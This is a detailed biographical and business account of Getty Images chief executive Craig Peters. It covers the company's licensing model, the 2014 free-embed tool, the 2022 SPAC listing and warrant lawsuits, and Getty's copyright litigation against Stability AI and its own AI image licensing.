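# Craig Peters: his career from WireImage to chief executive of Getty Images

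## From WireImage to chief operating officer of Getty Images, 2007–2018

Craig Peters has been chief executive of Getty Images, one of the largest sellers of photograph and video licences, since 2019. He joined the company in 2007, when it bought the celebrity picture agency WireImage, and worked there for more than eleven years before taking that role. He returned Getty to the stock market in 2022, led its response to AI image generators, and agreed a merger with its rival Shutterstock. The merger collapsed in 2026, a few months before Getty filed for bankruptcy.

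### How Getty Images earns money

Mark Getty and Jonathan Klein founded Getty Images in 1995. The company mostly sells licences, which let customers use an image in stated ways while the copyright stays with its owner. The owner is usually the photographer or filmmaker, whom the company calls a contributor. Contributors typically pay their own production costs, give the company the right to price and distribute their work worldwide, and receive a royalty when a customer licenses it. According to Getty Images' *Form 10-K* for 2024 (the annual report that a listed US company files with the regulator), the company had more than 583,000 contributors and paid them nearly $220 million that year. It also employed 110 staff photographers and videographers. It owns the copyright in their work and pays little or no royalty on it.

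Creative images, often called stock photographs, convey ideas for advertising and design. Editorial images record news, sport and entertainment, and newspapers want pictures of a particular event within minutes. Creative work brought in 58.9% of Getty's revenue in 2024 and editorial work 36.8%. The rest came from music, prints, data licensing and other services.

When Peters arrived, two kinds of licence dominated, rights-managed and royalty-free. The price of a rights-managed licence depends on how the picture will be used: where it will appear, for how long, in what medium, in how many copies, and whether anyone else may use it meanwhile. Getty Images' *Form 10-K* for 2007 contrasts a small photo in a brochure, distributed in one city for three months, with a year-long global campaign on billboards and in print. The campaign licence costs far more, even for the same photograph. With a royalty-free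 licence, the customer pays once and may use the picture in many projects. In 2007 the price depended on the size of the digital file. "Royalty-free" means that the customer owes nothing further, though the contributor still earns a royalty.

According to Selling Stock's *Getty Reports Q1 2007 Results* (2007), rights-managed licences fell from 45.5% of Getty's revenue in the last quarter of 2004 to 38.4% in the first quarter of 2007, while royalty-free licences rose from 33.7% to 39.0%. Getty had bought iStockphoto, now called iStock, for $50 million in February 2006. The site sold royalty-free pictures by amateurs and semi-professionals for as little as a dollar. At the end of 2007 it offered more than 2.5 million images, compared with about 2.1 million creative images on Getty's main site. Getty has since stopped selling rights-managed licences for creative images, and annual subscriptions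 supplied more than half of its revenue in 2024.

The cheap end of the market was already large in 2007. The best-documented part of Peters' work over the following years concerned pictures that people copied from the web without paying.

### Early career and the purchase of WireImage

Peters earned a bachelor's degree in finance at Ohio State University and an MBA at the Wharton School. Before WireImage, he worked for the photography company Eastman Kodak, the consultancy A. T. Kearney, Homestead.com (which the software company Intuit later bought), Fox Sports Interactive and the golf organisation PGA Tour, according to Getty Images' *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report for 2025. Zonebourse's *Craig Peters*, an investor-data page, gives his job titles: senior financial analyst at Kodak, consultant at A. T. Kearney, vice president for business development at both Homestead and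 Fox, and director of new media and strategic development at the PGA Tour. Neither source dates these jobs, and their exact order is uncertain.

The one firm date is 2005, when Peters accepted an Emmy while at the PGA Tour. The National Television Academy (2005) gave the award to TOURCast, a service on the tour's website, in a category for media technology that enhances television programmes. Its announcement named no individual. The Org's *Craig Peters*, a business directory profile, credits the award to Peters himself, but Getty's wording, that he "accepted" it, fits the announcement better.

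Peters went from golf to WireImage as senior vice president of new media and strategic development. WireImage photographed celebrities and entertainment events, and its owner, MediaVast, also had the brands FilmMagic and Contour Photos. Getty announced in February 2007 that it would buy MediaVast for about $200 million in cash. According to the announcement, available as CreativePro's *Getty Images Agrees to Acquire WireImage*, the agency had over 8.5 million images in its online archive and about 230 staff. Klein, then Getty's chief executive, wanted to expand the editorial business and develop podcasts, video and products for mobile phones. WireImage's key executives signed long-term agreements to stay.

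Getty completed the purchase in April 2007, and Peters became its vice president of footage, music and multimedia. Getty was then expanding its multimedia and music businesses. In *Getty Images to grow multimedia range* (Press Gazette, 2007), a Getty sales executive said photographers would record commentary on events they had covered, for newspaper groups that now wanted more than still pictures. In June Getty entered the music business by buying Pump Audio, which licensed songs by independent musicians.

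Peters had already worked at Getty for almost two years when it completed its purchase of Jupiterimages, a stock-picture business, in February 2009, so he did not join through that deal. Getty had agreed in October 2008 to buy Jupiterimages from its owner, Jupitermedia, for $96 million. His official biography lists neither company among his former employers.

### Connect, Flickr and the 2012 argument about copyright

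By August 2012 Peters was senior vice president of business development. PhotoShelter's *Getty Images on the New World of Content Licensing* (2012) called him "directly or indirectly responsible" for many of Getty's new products and acquisitions. The quotation doesn't specify his role in them, and PhotoShelter, which provides websites and sales tools to photographers, had reason to praise him. It was advertising a conference where he would speak, and a Getty subsidiary was sponsoring the conference.

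The product most clearly linked to his team is Connect, which Getty Images launched in February 2012 (Getty Images, 2012). Connect was an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data from another's. Without it, an editor had to leave the publishing program, search Getty's website, download a file and upload it again. Connect let publishers build Getty's search, pictures and captions into their own tools and place images directly on a page. It also suggested pictures to match the editor's text. Peters argued that it made proper use easier, "with the right rights", and let other businesses build services on Getty's library. Getty still sells this kind of access, and services that use it include the design site Canva.

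The Flickr Collection gave Getty more pictures to license. Flickr is a website where people share photographs, most of which they never meant to sell. Getty invited Flickr users to submit work through a group named Call for Artists, and its editors chose what to license. The group had 86,000 members when Getty closed it in March 2012, probably because the editors could not keep up. After that, editors searched Flickr themselves for subjects they lacked, and users could mark their own pictures as available so that buyers could request a licence from the Flickr page. PhotoShelter dates the collection to Peters' time at Getty but does not describe it as his project.

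In spring 2011 Getty had also bought PicScout, whose software finds copies of an image across the web, even slightly altered ones. The software helped with enforcement by showing Getty who was using a picture without a licence. It could also lead to sales, because a browser add-on marked registered images with an icon through which buyers could find the licence.

Peters set out the thinking behind such products in a statement for the 2012 conference. He blamed the state of copyright online on individuals who used protected work without permission, platforms that did little to stop them and often made copying easier, and copyright owners who "cling to traditional models" when they could offer a "broad-based, simple and economically viable solution". The criticism of owners was unusual from an executive whose company made its money by licensing copyrights. If people infringe partly because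 the legal way to use a work is slow, expensive or hard to find, lawsuits alone will not stop them, and owners have to provide a better one.

Klein shared this view. In Getty Images' 2012 citizenship report, *Where We Stand*, he listed "easy, legal access to digital content" with copyright and press freedom among the issues at the heart of the business. Getty was nonetheless known for the opposite approach. Since about 2008 it had been sending website owners letters demanding substantial payments for unlicensed pictures. It billed one English church £6,000 for photographs that a volunteer had apparently put on the church's website.

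### Free embedding from March 2014

Getty put the argument into practice on 5 March 2014, when it let anyone display more than 35 million images, most of its library, online without charge for non-commercial purposes. The International Business Times reported that this was the first time in its 19 years that Getty had allowed free use. Peters, by now senior vice president of business development, content and marketing, explained the decision in British Journal of Photography's *Getty Images makes 35 million images free to use* (2014). He said most infringement of this sort came from "self-publishers" who knew little about copyright and had no budget for pictures. They found an image through a search engine or on a paying customer's site and copied it without a watermark. Getty could not control this, he said, because of the way the internet had developed.

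To use a picture, a blogger searched Getty's site, copied a short piece of HTML and pasted it into a post. When a reader opened the post, the code fetched the picture from Getty's servers and displayed it in a frame 594 pixels wide. The photographer's name, the collection and Getty's logo appeared with it, and the blogger could not remove them or resize the frame, as British Journal of Photography's *10 things you need to know about Getty's embed tool* (2014) explained. A link led to the picture's page on Getty's site, where a business could buy a licence.

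Getty hosts the file of an embedded picture, so it can withdraw the picture, count its viewers and change what appears in the frame. Someone who right-clicks and saves a photograph has a separate copy that the owner cannot track. Embedding could make Getty money. Some viewers with a commercial need would click through and pay. Getty also reserved the right to place advertisements in the frame, and Peters cited YouTube, which earns money from advertising on embedded videos. He expected advertisements soon, though Getty had not decided what they would look like. Records of who used which pictures, and how, would help Getty decide what to commission.

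Getty did not allow free embedding for commercial use, meaning use that promoted a product, a service or a business. A car dealer could not advertise with an embedded photo of a Ferrari, but a fan could use one on a blog about the car, even if the blog earned money from Google's advertisements. Newspapers could embed pictures beside articles, although Peters doubted that they would want a fixed frame with Getty's branding. Creative Commons (2014), the organisation behind a widely used set of free licences, noted that none of its own licences confines a work to a specific purpose such as editorial use. Getty excluded two prestigious collections, Reportage and Contour. It also did not promise to cover users if a picture led to a legal claim, according to guidance for contributors in PhotoShelter's *Getty Images Image Embed*.

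Contributors could not opt out, and many were angry. Darren Carroll, a photographer in Texas, feared that the decision would weaken his claims against infringers, because a court awarding damages may consider what a licence would have cost, and Getty had in effect set the price of a small editorial web image at zero. That would also hurt photographers who had never signed with Getty. Jeff Moore, chairman of the British Press Photographers' Association, expected freelancers and small agencies that relied on minor internet sales to lose money first. In an interview for *BPPA denounces Getty move as ‘massively cynical’* (Laurent, 2014), he called the decision "massively cynical" but also saw a "sad inevitability" in it.

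Others doubted that photographers would see much of any new money. YouTube gave video makers 55% of advertising income, whereas PhotoShelter estimated Getty's royalties at around 35%, and Getty had not disclosed a split for embedded pictures. Greg Smith of the National Press Photographers Association in the US was not encouraged by what Getty's iStockphoto paid. "10 percent of a little bit doesn't mean a lot to me," he told the British Journal of Photography (*Concerns mount over Getty Images’ free-for-all*, 2014). He welcomed the credit lines but said they do not pay bills. Eugene Mopsik, who ran the American Society of Media Photographers, asked what would make people who already copied pictures for free switch to the embed code.

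Peters told PhotoShelter that people were already exploiting the disputed photographs without permission, and that the industry could either do nothing or try to build a solution. He also insisted that Getty's paid licensing would not suffer, that the company would continue to pursue infringers, and that other agencies could share the tool.

Whether Getty and its contributors lost anything depends largely on who embedded the pictures. They gave up nothing when the user was a blogger who would never have paid, and they gained a credit and a link. Peters had good grounds to think that most infringers were like this, but Getty's terms also allowed embedding by news sites and blogs with advertising, some of which might have bought a licence. His answer does not answer Carroll's point either, since a price of zero can weaken a claim no matter who set it. Mopsik's doubt also applied to Getty's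 own hopes, because without wide use Getty would have little data and few viewers for advertisements. Nick Herman, an executive at a mobile advertising company, warned PhotoShelter that margins in that business were thin anyway. Ten years later, Getty's list of the sources of its smaller revenues for 2024 included music, prints and data licensing but not advertising on embedded pictures.

According to his official biography, Peters held leadership roles at Getty in content, product, marketing, technology and business development before becoming chief operating officer. The biography doesn't say when he took that post, but he had a different title in March 2014, so it must have been later. Getty was privately owned throughout these years, which probably explains why there is so little public record of his promotions. The investment firm Hellman & Friedman took the company private in 2008 and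 sold it to the Carlyle Group, another investment firm, for $3.3 billion in 2012. The Getty family regained control in 2018, and Peters succeeded Dawn Airey as chief executive in January 2019.

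## Chief executive from 2019 and the 2022 stock market listing

### A new owner and a new chief executive

Peters's appointment as chief executive coincided with a change of owner. In September 2018 the Getty family agreed to buy out the Carlyle Group, which held 51% of the company. The family paid partly in cash and partly in units that let Carlyle keep an interest in the company's growth, according to the company's announcement (Getty Images, 2018). Mark Getty led the purchase and became chairman, with Jonathan Klein as his deputy. Dawn Airey, chief executive since 2015, would move to a non-executive seat on the board at the end of the year, and Peters would replace her.

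Airey said she had made Peters chief operating officer "with a view to him becoming the CEO", and that the sale was a natural moment to hand over. The sale therefore probably affected when he got the job more than whether he got it, although the family could have chosen someone else. His amended contract took effect on 1 January 2019 and ran to the end of 2021, after which it renewed each year unless either side gave notice.

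When Peters took over, the company also had debts to refinance. It planned to use some mix of new loans, senior notes (a type of bond) and preferred equity, whose holders receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do. Management expected to reduce the debt over the next five years with spare cash from the business.

In *Getty Images’ Craig Peters on the one thing often overlooked*, a 2019 interview in The CEO Magazine, Peters said he hoped to increase Getty's customers from roughly one million to 10 million or even 100 million. He also argued that people who talk about innovation think of technology and business models but forget the pictures themselves. His examples included Getty's ban on body retouching in its creative images and its work on how pictures portray women.

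Two early decisions fit the aim of reaching more people. In 2019 Getty announced that it would phase out rights-managed licences for creative images in favour of royalty-free ones, because customers' needs had changed. Pricing each use separately had suited large advertising campaigns better than small businesses. In March 2021 Getty bought Unsplash, a website that offers free photographs, for an undisclosed sum. Unsplash gave Getty an audience that was not paying for pictures, as free embedding had been meant to do in 2014. It is unclear how far Peters himself drove either decision.

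### Going public through a shell company

In December 2021 Getty announced that it would return to the stock market by merging with CC Neuberger Principal Holdings II, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed shell company that raises cash from investors and then finds a private company to merge with. The private company gets a stock market listing and any cash the investors leave in the shell.

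This shell had gone public in August 2020, raising $828 million by selling 82.8 million units at $10 each. Each unit combined one share with a quarter of a warrant, and investors could trade the two separately. A whole warrant gave its holder the right to buy one share from the company at $11.50 for up to five years. The units contained 20.7 million whole warrants in total, and the shell sold another 18.56 million privately, according to an October 2023 federal court ruling, *Alta Partners, LLC v. Getty Images Holdings, Inc.* (FindLaw).

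Before the merger closed, the shell's shareholders could take back $10 a share or let their shares become Getty shares. About 99.4% chose the cash, according to Judge Chin's appeal ruling in *Alta Partners, LLC et al. v. Getty Images Holdings, Inc* (2026). That left about $5 million of the shell's $828 million. Getty funded the deal partly by issuing shares privately. The withdrawals suggest that few of these investors thought a Getty share was worth more than $10, though they also gave up little by leaving, since they could keep their warrants.

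The merger closed on 22 July 2022, and Getty's shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange that month under the symbol GETY. A merger like this needed the consent of the owners, chiefly the Getty family. It is unclear whether Peters proposed the merger.

### The share price from 2022 to 2026

The withdrawals left only 508,311 shares for the public to trade, because restrictions stopped many other shareholders from selling. Getty disclosed this on 28 July. The share price rose from $10.50 that day to $26.15 the next, and ranged from $24.93 to $33.93 over the following four weeks.

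An expert witness for Getty later attributed the jump to the shortage of shares and perhaps to a short squeeze. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price rises, they may have to buy quickly to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. The expert based the squeeze explanation on market rumours, but shares were in fact scarce, and no change in Getty's business was large enough to explain why the price more than doubled overnight.

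Getty's share price began to slide at the end of August. On 15 September the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, cleared the registration of another 400.8 million Getty shares, and the next day the price closed at $8.49. By October it was below $5. In April 2023 the activist investor Trillium Capital offered $4 billion for the company, nearly twice its market value. Getty turned the offer down and questioned whether it was credible.

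The shares closed at $1.66 on 30 June 2025, according to an SEC filing by Getty Images, and at $1.34 at the end of that year. A shareholder who had turned down the $10 in 2022 and kept the shares had lost 83% by June 2025. The exchange delisted the shares in 2026.

### New options for old

By early February 2026 Getty shares had fallen to $1.32, so Peters had no reason to use his 6,134,862 stock options, which let him buy shares only at higher prices. An option, like a warrant, gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, but a company grants options to its staff as part of their pay. Peters had received about 1.9 million options in 2017 at $3.13 a share, 2.7 million in April 2019 at $2.74, and 1.5 million in March 2023 at $6, $8 and $10.

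In a notice to shareholders, Getty Images (2026) said it planned to open a stock option exchange on about 2 March 2026 for some 202 employees and directors. They could swap old options for fewer new ones with a lower exercise price and a new ten-year term. Options priced below $4 would be repriced at the market price on the day of the exchange. The price of more expensive options would be halved, but not below the market price. They would give up between 1.7 and 7.6 old options for each new one, ratios Getty meant to make the new options worth about as much as the old.

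If Peters exchanged all the options he could, he would receive about 1,945,468 new ones. The notice lists what each executive could receive, but it was issued too early to show who took part. Getty argued that options with almost no chance of paying out no longer motivated people or gave them a reason to stay, though ordinary shareholders could not lower the price they had paid for their shares.

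The board approved the plan in December 2025. Peters was a director, but his vote is not on record. The Getty family and an affiliate of the American industrial group Koch then gave written consent. Together they held about 74% of the shares, so no other shareholder needed to vote. Peters signed the notice as chief executive.

### Why Getty refused the warrants

The costliest consequence of the listing came from the warrants. Holders could exercise them from 22 August 2022, thirty days after the merger, by paying $11.50 for a share then trading at nearly $30. The warrant agreement allowed this only if a registration statement covering the shares was in effect and the prospectus was current. A registration statement is the SEC filing that allows a company to sell securities to the public, and the prospectus is the part that describes the company and the securities to investors.

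CRCM, a pair of investment funds, tried to exercise 3,010,764 warrants on 22 and 23 August, and Alta Partners tried to exercise 2,066,371 on 24 August. Getty refused both, saying that they had to wait for a Form S-1, which it had submitted on 9 August. The shell had already registered the shares on a Form S-4, a filing for mergers, which took effect on 30 June. Getty argued in court that the S-4 covered only the offer of the shares and did not allow Getty to issue and sell them. It also argued that the prospectus was out of date, although there is no evidence that it gave this reason in August.

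The S-1 took effect on 15 September, and the next morning the shares opened at $11.25, below the warrants' exercise price. Three days later Getty announced that it would redeem all remaining warrants for one cent each. The warrant agreement allowed this if the shares had traded at $18 or more on twenty of the previous thirty trading days. The high August prices, which warrant holders had been unable to profit from, met that test. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, found that the redemption itself followed the terms of the agreement.

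The delay coincided with a large gain for Getty's insiders. Under the merger agreement, former owners of the private company would receive extra shares in three stages if the price stayed above $12.50, $15 and $17.50 for twenty of thirty trading days. When the warrants became exercisable, the price had been above all three levels for sixteen trading days. Millions of new shares from warrant exercises could have pushed the price down, but it stayed high enough for the insiders to qualify for 59 million shares on 25 August.

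Alta's lawsuit accused Getty of scheming to restrict the supply of shares so that insiders could collect hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty Images Sued for Blocking Warrants From Being Exercised* (2022). The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but the courts never ruled on motive because they only had to decide whether Getty had broken the contract. Neither the trial ruling nor the appeal ruling names Peters, and neither identifies who decided to refuse the warrants or which insiders received shares. As chief executive, Peters was responsible for the company's conduct, but his part in this decision is unknown.

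### Why the investors won

Rakoff ruled for Alta and CRCM in October 2023 without a trial. The warrant agreement required an effective registration statement "with respect to" the shares, and he found nothing in it, or in securities law, that required separate registrations for the offer and the sale. Getty's own S-1 weakened its case because it listed the warrant shares as "previously registered" on the S-4, stated that no further fee was due on them, and acknowledged that some might be sold before the S-1 took effect.

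Getty's expert had found that most companies in a sample of SPAC mergers also filed both forms. Rakoff gave this little weight because a newly listed company may file an S-1 to register other shares, and because the sample did not show whether those companies had made warrant holders wait.

Getty argued that the original prospectus was no longer current because the S-1 contained newer information, including another quarter's results and the 99.4% withdrawal figure. A federal appeals court upheld Rakoff's decision by two votes to one in January 2026. Chin wrote for the majority that a prospectus stops being current only when it lacks something that would significantly change a reasonable investor's view. The original was 800 pages long and covered a range of withdrawal scenarios. Getty had also published the actual figure and the new results elsewhere before the investors tried to exercise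 their warrants.

Judge Steven Menashi dissented on this point. He read "current" in its ordinary sense, up to date, and thought publishing facts in other filings did not update the prospectus. He would have sent the case back for further proceedings. His reading is somewhat persuasive because the contract did not define the word, but it would have helped Getty only with the prospectus, and he did not defend Getty's argument about the registration statement.

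### What a warrant was worth

The court measured the investors' loss by subtracting the $11.50 exercise price from the market price on the day each tried to exercise. New York law takes the market price as the midpoint between the day's highest and lowest trades. For Alta, on 24 August, that midpoint works out at $29.38:

$29.38 − $11.50 = $17.88 per warrant

Multiplied by 2,066,371 warrants, this gives Alta's award of $36,946,713. CRCM received $50,967,348, and interest came on top of both sums.

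Getty objected that nobody could have made $17.88 a warrant. Alta and CRCM wanted about 5.1 million shares, ten times the number then available for public trading, and Getty's expert argued that so many new shares would have driven the price below $11.50. The economic argument was at least partly right, since the two investors could hardly have sold all those shares at $29. But New York law measures the loss by the market price on the day of the breach and resolves doubts about the amount against the party that broke the contract. Getty could not show what the price would have been if it had honoured the warrants, because its refusal to do so had made that impossible to know.

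Alta bought nearly 11.6 million more warrants, including 1.1 million from Getty, after Getty refused to let it exercise the ones it held. It sought over $200 million for these later purchases and received nothing. It could not show that the previous holders of the warrants it bought on the exchange would have exercised them, and it bought the rest knowing that Getty was refusing to let holders exercise.

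### The bill

Getty asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision threatened to "upend securities law", as Corso reported in *Getty Wants 2nd Circ. To Rehear $100M Investor Dispute* (2026). The request failed, and on 23 April 2026 Getty paid Alta and CRCM $110.9 million, including interest. It borrowed $120 million the same day, partly to cover the payment, according to second-quarter results from Getty Images (2026). Getty received $31.5 million that quarter from insurance connected with the warrant litigation. If Getty had accepted the warrants in August 2022, the two investors would have paid it about $58 million for new shares.

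Other holders relied on the same finding. In August 2025 Rakoff awarded two individual investors more than $7.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty Images Ordered to Pay $7.8 Million to Two Warrant Holders* (2025). A larger group, led by Funicular Funds, had sued in a New York state court in July 2024, and the court ruled for them on 9 June 2026. Some holders still had to supply letters authorising the claims, according to Getty Images' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which also reported the ruling.

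On 27 July the state court entered judgments of $67.8 million plus 9% annual interest, or about $6.1 million a year. Getty appealed, according to Schrader's *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (2026), but three months later it proposed a bankruptcy plan that would cancel the remaining warrant claims without payment.

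## Generative AI: refusing, suing, building and licensing

### A ban on AI-generated pictures

Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion, which generates images from typed descriptions, in August 2022, a month after Getty returned to the stock market. Later that year, Getty banned contributors from uploading images made with Stable Diffusion or similar tools, such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E. It also said it would remove those already on its site, Gizmodo reported. Contributors could still use Photoshop and other editing software on work they had made themselves.

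Peters gave legal reasons for the ban. AI companies had trained many image generators on pictures and captions copied from the web, and it was unclear whether photographers, or the people in their photographs, might have a claim over the results. A customer who licensed such a picture for an advertisement could have ended up in a dispute. Peters thought some companies were reckless in dismissing these questions, and said their conduct might be illegal. He did not object to AI itself, and pointed to Getty's partnership with Bria, a company that makes AI image tools.

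The ban has lasted. Peters said in 2023 that the library would remain reserved for "real people doing real things in real places", according to O'Brien's *Getty Images' up to $1.8 trillion lawsuit about AI plagiarism* (2023). In October 2026 Getty's cheaper site, iStock, still promised that humans had made every picture in its library. It also urged customers to change those pictures with its AI tools, which Juniper complained about in *“Always AI-free” says iStock* (2026). Offering the tools doesn't break the promise, which covers only the pictures iStock supplies. But people who see an edited picture in an advertisement can't tell how much of it is still a photograph.

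### Suing Stability AI

In early 2023 Getty sued Stability AI in London and in a US federal court in Delaware, alleging that the company had copied more than 12 million photographs and their captions to build a competing business. In the American case, Getty sought up to $150,000 per work. For 12 million works that would be $1.8 trillion, a theoretical maximum that no court is likely to come close to awarding. Later that year, Peters objected to how generative AI services were built, how they treated creators' rights and how they contributed to deepfakes.

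The British case depended on how Stable Diffusion works. The model consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how it turns a description into a picture. The weights start as random values, and during training a computer adjusts them slightly, over and over, as it processes huge numbers of pictures and captions. The finished model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by the user's description. It does not consult or store the training pictures, and Getty accepted this in court.

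Getty had to argue its case against three defences, and by the end of the trial in June 2025 it had dropped most of its copyright claims.

Stability AI could answer that the training had happened abroad, that the company had since blocked the prompts that produced the offending pictures, and that the model contained no copies.

The claim about training ended because British copyright law covers copying done in Britain, and Getty conceded that it had no evidence anyone had trained Stable Diffusion there. Blocking the prompts had already given Getty most of what it could have won on a claim about the model's output, which made that claim largely pointless. A related claim about rights in Getty's database ended with the other two.

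In a December 2025 High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith remarked that Getty had pursued these claims "at vast expense". She dismissed them, but had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest a court had decided them. The case therefore left open whether it is lawful to train a model in Britain on copyrighted pictures without permission.

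### Why the model was not an "infringing copy"

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself. British law forbids businesses from importing or distributing an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training involved copying its photographs, so the resulting model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed.

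Smith rejected this in November 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). She agreed with Getty that an "article" could be an electronic file as well as a physical object. But she held that an infringing copy had to be a copy, and so must have contained the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it held a copy of the work. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's photographs, even though the computers used for training had.

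Getty warned that companies could escape British copyright law by copying works abroad and importing the product. Smith replied that Parliament could not have meant the law to cover a model that was not a copy. Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of "copy", but it leaves the gap Getty described. She gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the question before and reasonable lawyers might disagree.

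The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. No judgment appears to have been published by early December. Smith found that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and that each download counted as an import. But people who used the model through DreamStudio, Stability AI's website, imported nothing, because the model stayed on servers abroad. Even if Getty wins, a developer could therefore avoid this kind of claim by offering its model only as an online service.

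Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks, the translucent labels that Getty places over unlicensed pictures. Smith found infringement based on three example pictures, two with iStock watermarks and one with a Getty watermark. She called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". It was impossible to know how many such pictures users had made, and there was no evidence that anyone in Britain had produced one with the later versions. She also rejected the claim that the watermarks had damaged Getty's reputation, and awarded no additional damages. By December 2025 Stability AI had retired all the versions concerned.

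The judgment also matters to contributors, because Getty based its copyright claim on photographs it owned or held under an exclusive licence. Smith ruled that only half of 14 sample agreements gave Getty an exclusive licence.

### The California case

The American case may get further on training. Stability AI had asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case or move it to California. On 14 August 2025, before the court ruled, Getty dropped the case and sued again in the Northern District of California. After more than two years, the Delaware court had not decided whether the copying was lawful. In its new complaint, Getty Images (2025) cited Stability AI's admission that some of the people who developed Stable Diffusion had worked in California. Getty should therefore find it easier than in London to connect the training to the country whose law it relies on.

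The complaint again alleges that Stability AI copied at least 12 million photographs from Getty's websites, and adds that it took others from the sites of Getty's customers. Getty's terms of use prohibited this, and Stability AI did not try to negotiate a licence. Getty also accuses the company of infringing its trade marks and of removing or falsifying copyright information, such as the credit in a watermark.

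Stability AI (2025) attacked these additional claims in a brief that November. It argued that Getty had not plausibly alleged that the company acted knowingly or with specific intent, both of which the law on copyright information requires. It noted that Getty had won with the same argument when sued by the picture agency Zuma Press. On trade marks, it argued that an unintended and "grotesque" imitation of a watermark was not a use of the mark in commerce, and that Getty's own description of the pictures made confusion implausible. That last point has some force, since the worse the pictures look, the less likely people are to think Getty supplied them, though Getty can reply that ugly pictures bearing its name do a different kind of harm.

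According to Schrader, the two sides were exchanging evidence when Getty issued its report for the second quarter of 2026. The court had not yet decided whether the training was lawful.

### Getty's own generator

Getty launched its own image generator, Generative AI by Getty Images, on 25 September 2023, while both lawsuits were pending. It built the service with the chipmaker Nvidia, using Nvidia's Edify model, and also offered a version through iStock. Peters said the collaboration with Nvidia had begun before the legal action. He presented the service as safe for businesses because it "wasn't trained on the open internet with stolen imagery".

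The training pictures came from Getty's licensed creative library and did not include its news photographs. Getty offered customers "full indemnification for commercial use", a promise to cover them if someone brought a legal claim over a picture they had generated. The promise was valuable to advertisers, who had been wary of AI tools because they feared lawsuits. It also gave Getty a financial reason to be careful about what went into the model.

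The generator refused requests for recognisable people or brands. Peters demonstrated this to O'Brien by asking for President Joe Biden on a surfboard. He said it could not produce a fake picture of an attack on the Pentagon either. One refused request is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but leaving the news photographs out of the training data probably helped, since the model had fewer pictures of politicians and real events to learn from.

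Contributors whose pictures were in the training set would receive a share of the revenue over time. Peters contrasted this with a single payment or none. Under his arrangement, contributors earn more if the generator succeeds, but they also carry the risk that it won't. He did not tell O'Brien how large their share would be or how Getty would divide it among them. By August 2025, Getty was offering the generator in partnership with Bria and said it still paid the creators.

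### Licences to display and licences to train

Getty also licenses pictures to AI companies, and the permitted uses vary. A display licence lets a company show a photograph to its users, for example beside the answer to a question, while a training licence lets it use the photograph to adjust a model's weights. A company can stop displaying a photograph when the licence ends, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. Training can also help the company build a product that competes with the photographs.

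Getty announced its agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026) explained in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that licensed pictures would appear in ChatGPT's search results, but OpenAI could not use them to train its models. An earlier agreement with Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, also covers display only. Peters said the OpenAI deal would make AI search "more useful and more trustworthy". The full terms are not public. OpenAI pays to display the pictures, unlike the sites that embedded Getty's photographs in 2014, but users who want to reproduce a picture they find in ChatGPT still need a licence from Getty, much as a business did when it clicked on an embedded photograph.

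Getty also sells training licences. In its California complaint, it says it has licensed "millions of suitable digital assets" to technology companies for purposes related to AI, with safeguards for photographers and the people in their pictures. It does not name the companies. Shutterstock has been more open about such deals, and its partners include OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

Getty has probably earned little from training licences so far. They most likely fall under data licensing, one of several smaller sources that together made up 4.3% of Getty's revenue in 2024.

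### Peters' argument about copyright

In 2012 Peters urged copyright owners to make legal use easier, but on AI he has mostly addressed the companies that use their work. His fullest statement is a Fortune article, *Respecting fair use rules won't prevent AI from curing cancer* (Peters, 2024). Fair use is the American rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work, among other things.

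PetaPixel's *Getty Images CEO Calls AI Training Models ‘Pure Theft’* (2024) reported that Peters called copying photographs and other work from the open web to train commercial models "pure theft", while noting that Getty had an interest in the question. He was replying in part to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Slashdot's *Getty Images CEO Says Content-Scraping AI Groups Use 'Pure Theft' For Profit* summarised the position Peters opposed as the claim that all web content is fair use for AI training.

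Peters did not want to ban all unlicensed training. He wrote that courts should judge fair use "on a case-by-case basis" because AI covers many models and purposes. A model that helps to cure cancer does not reduce the value of Kevin Bacon's performances, and one that addresses climate change does not harm Billie Eilish's music. Getty would not object to such uses even if they were commercial, according to the extracts in Music Business Worldwide's *The CEO of Getty Images just delivered a public smackdown*. An image generator sold to Getty's own customers is different because its pictures can replace the ones it was trained on.

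This is a reasonable way to separate the cases, and it reflects the weight that US courts give to market harm. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which may be used for both chemistry research and advertising, because the copying happens during training, before anyone knows all the uses. The phrase "pure theft" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, since if fair use depends on the case, some of this copying may turn out to be lawful.

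Peters has also said that Getty can't afford to take every infringer to court. Jacobs reports in *Getty Images CEO warns it can't afford to fight* that Peters told CNBC the Stability AI case alone had cost Getty a great deal. The British trial supports his point, since Getty spent heavily on claims that it then dropped. A photographer working alone is even less able to bring such a case, although artists can sometimes share the cost, as a group suing Stability AI in the United States has done.

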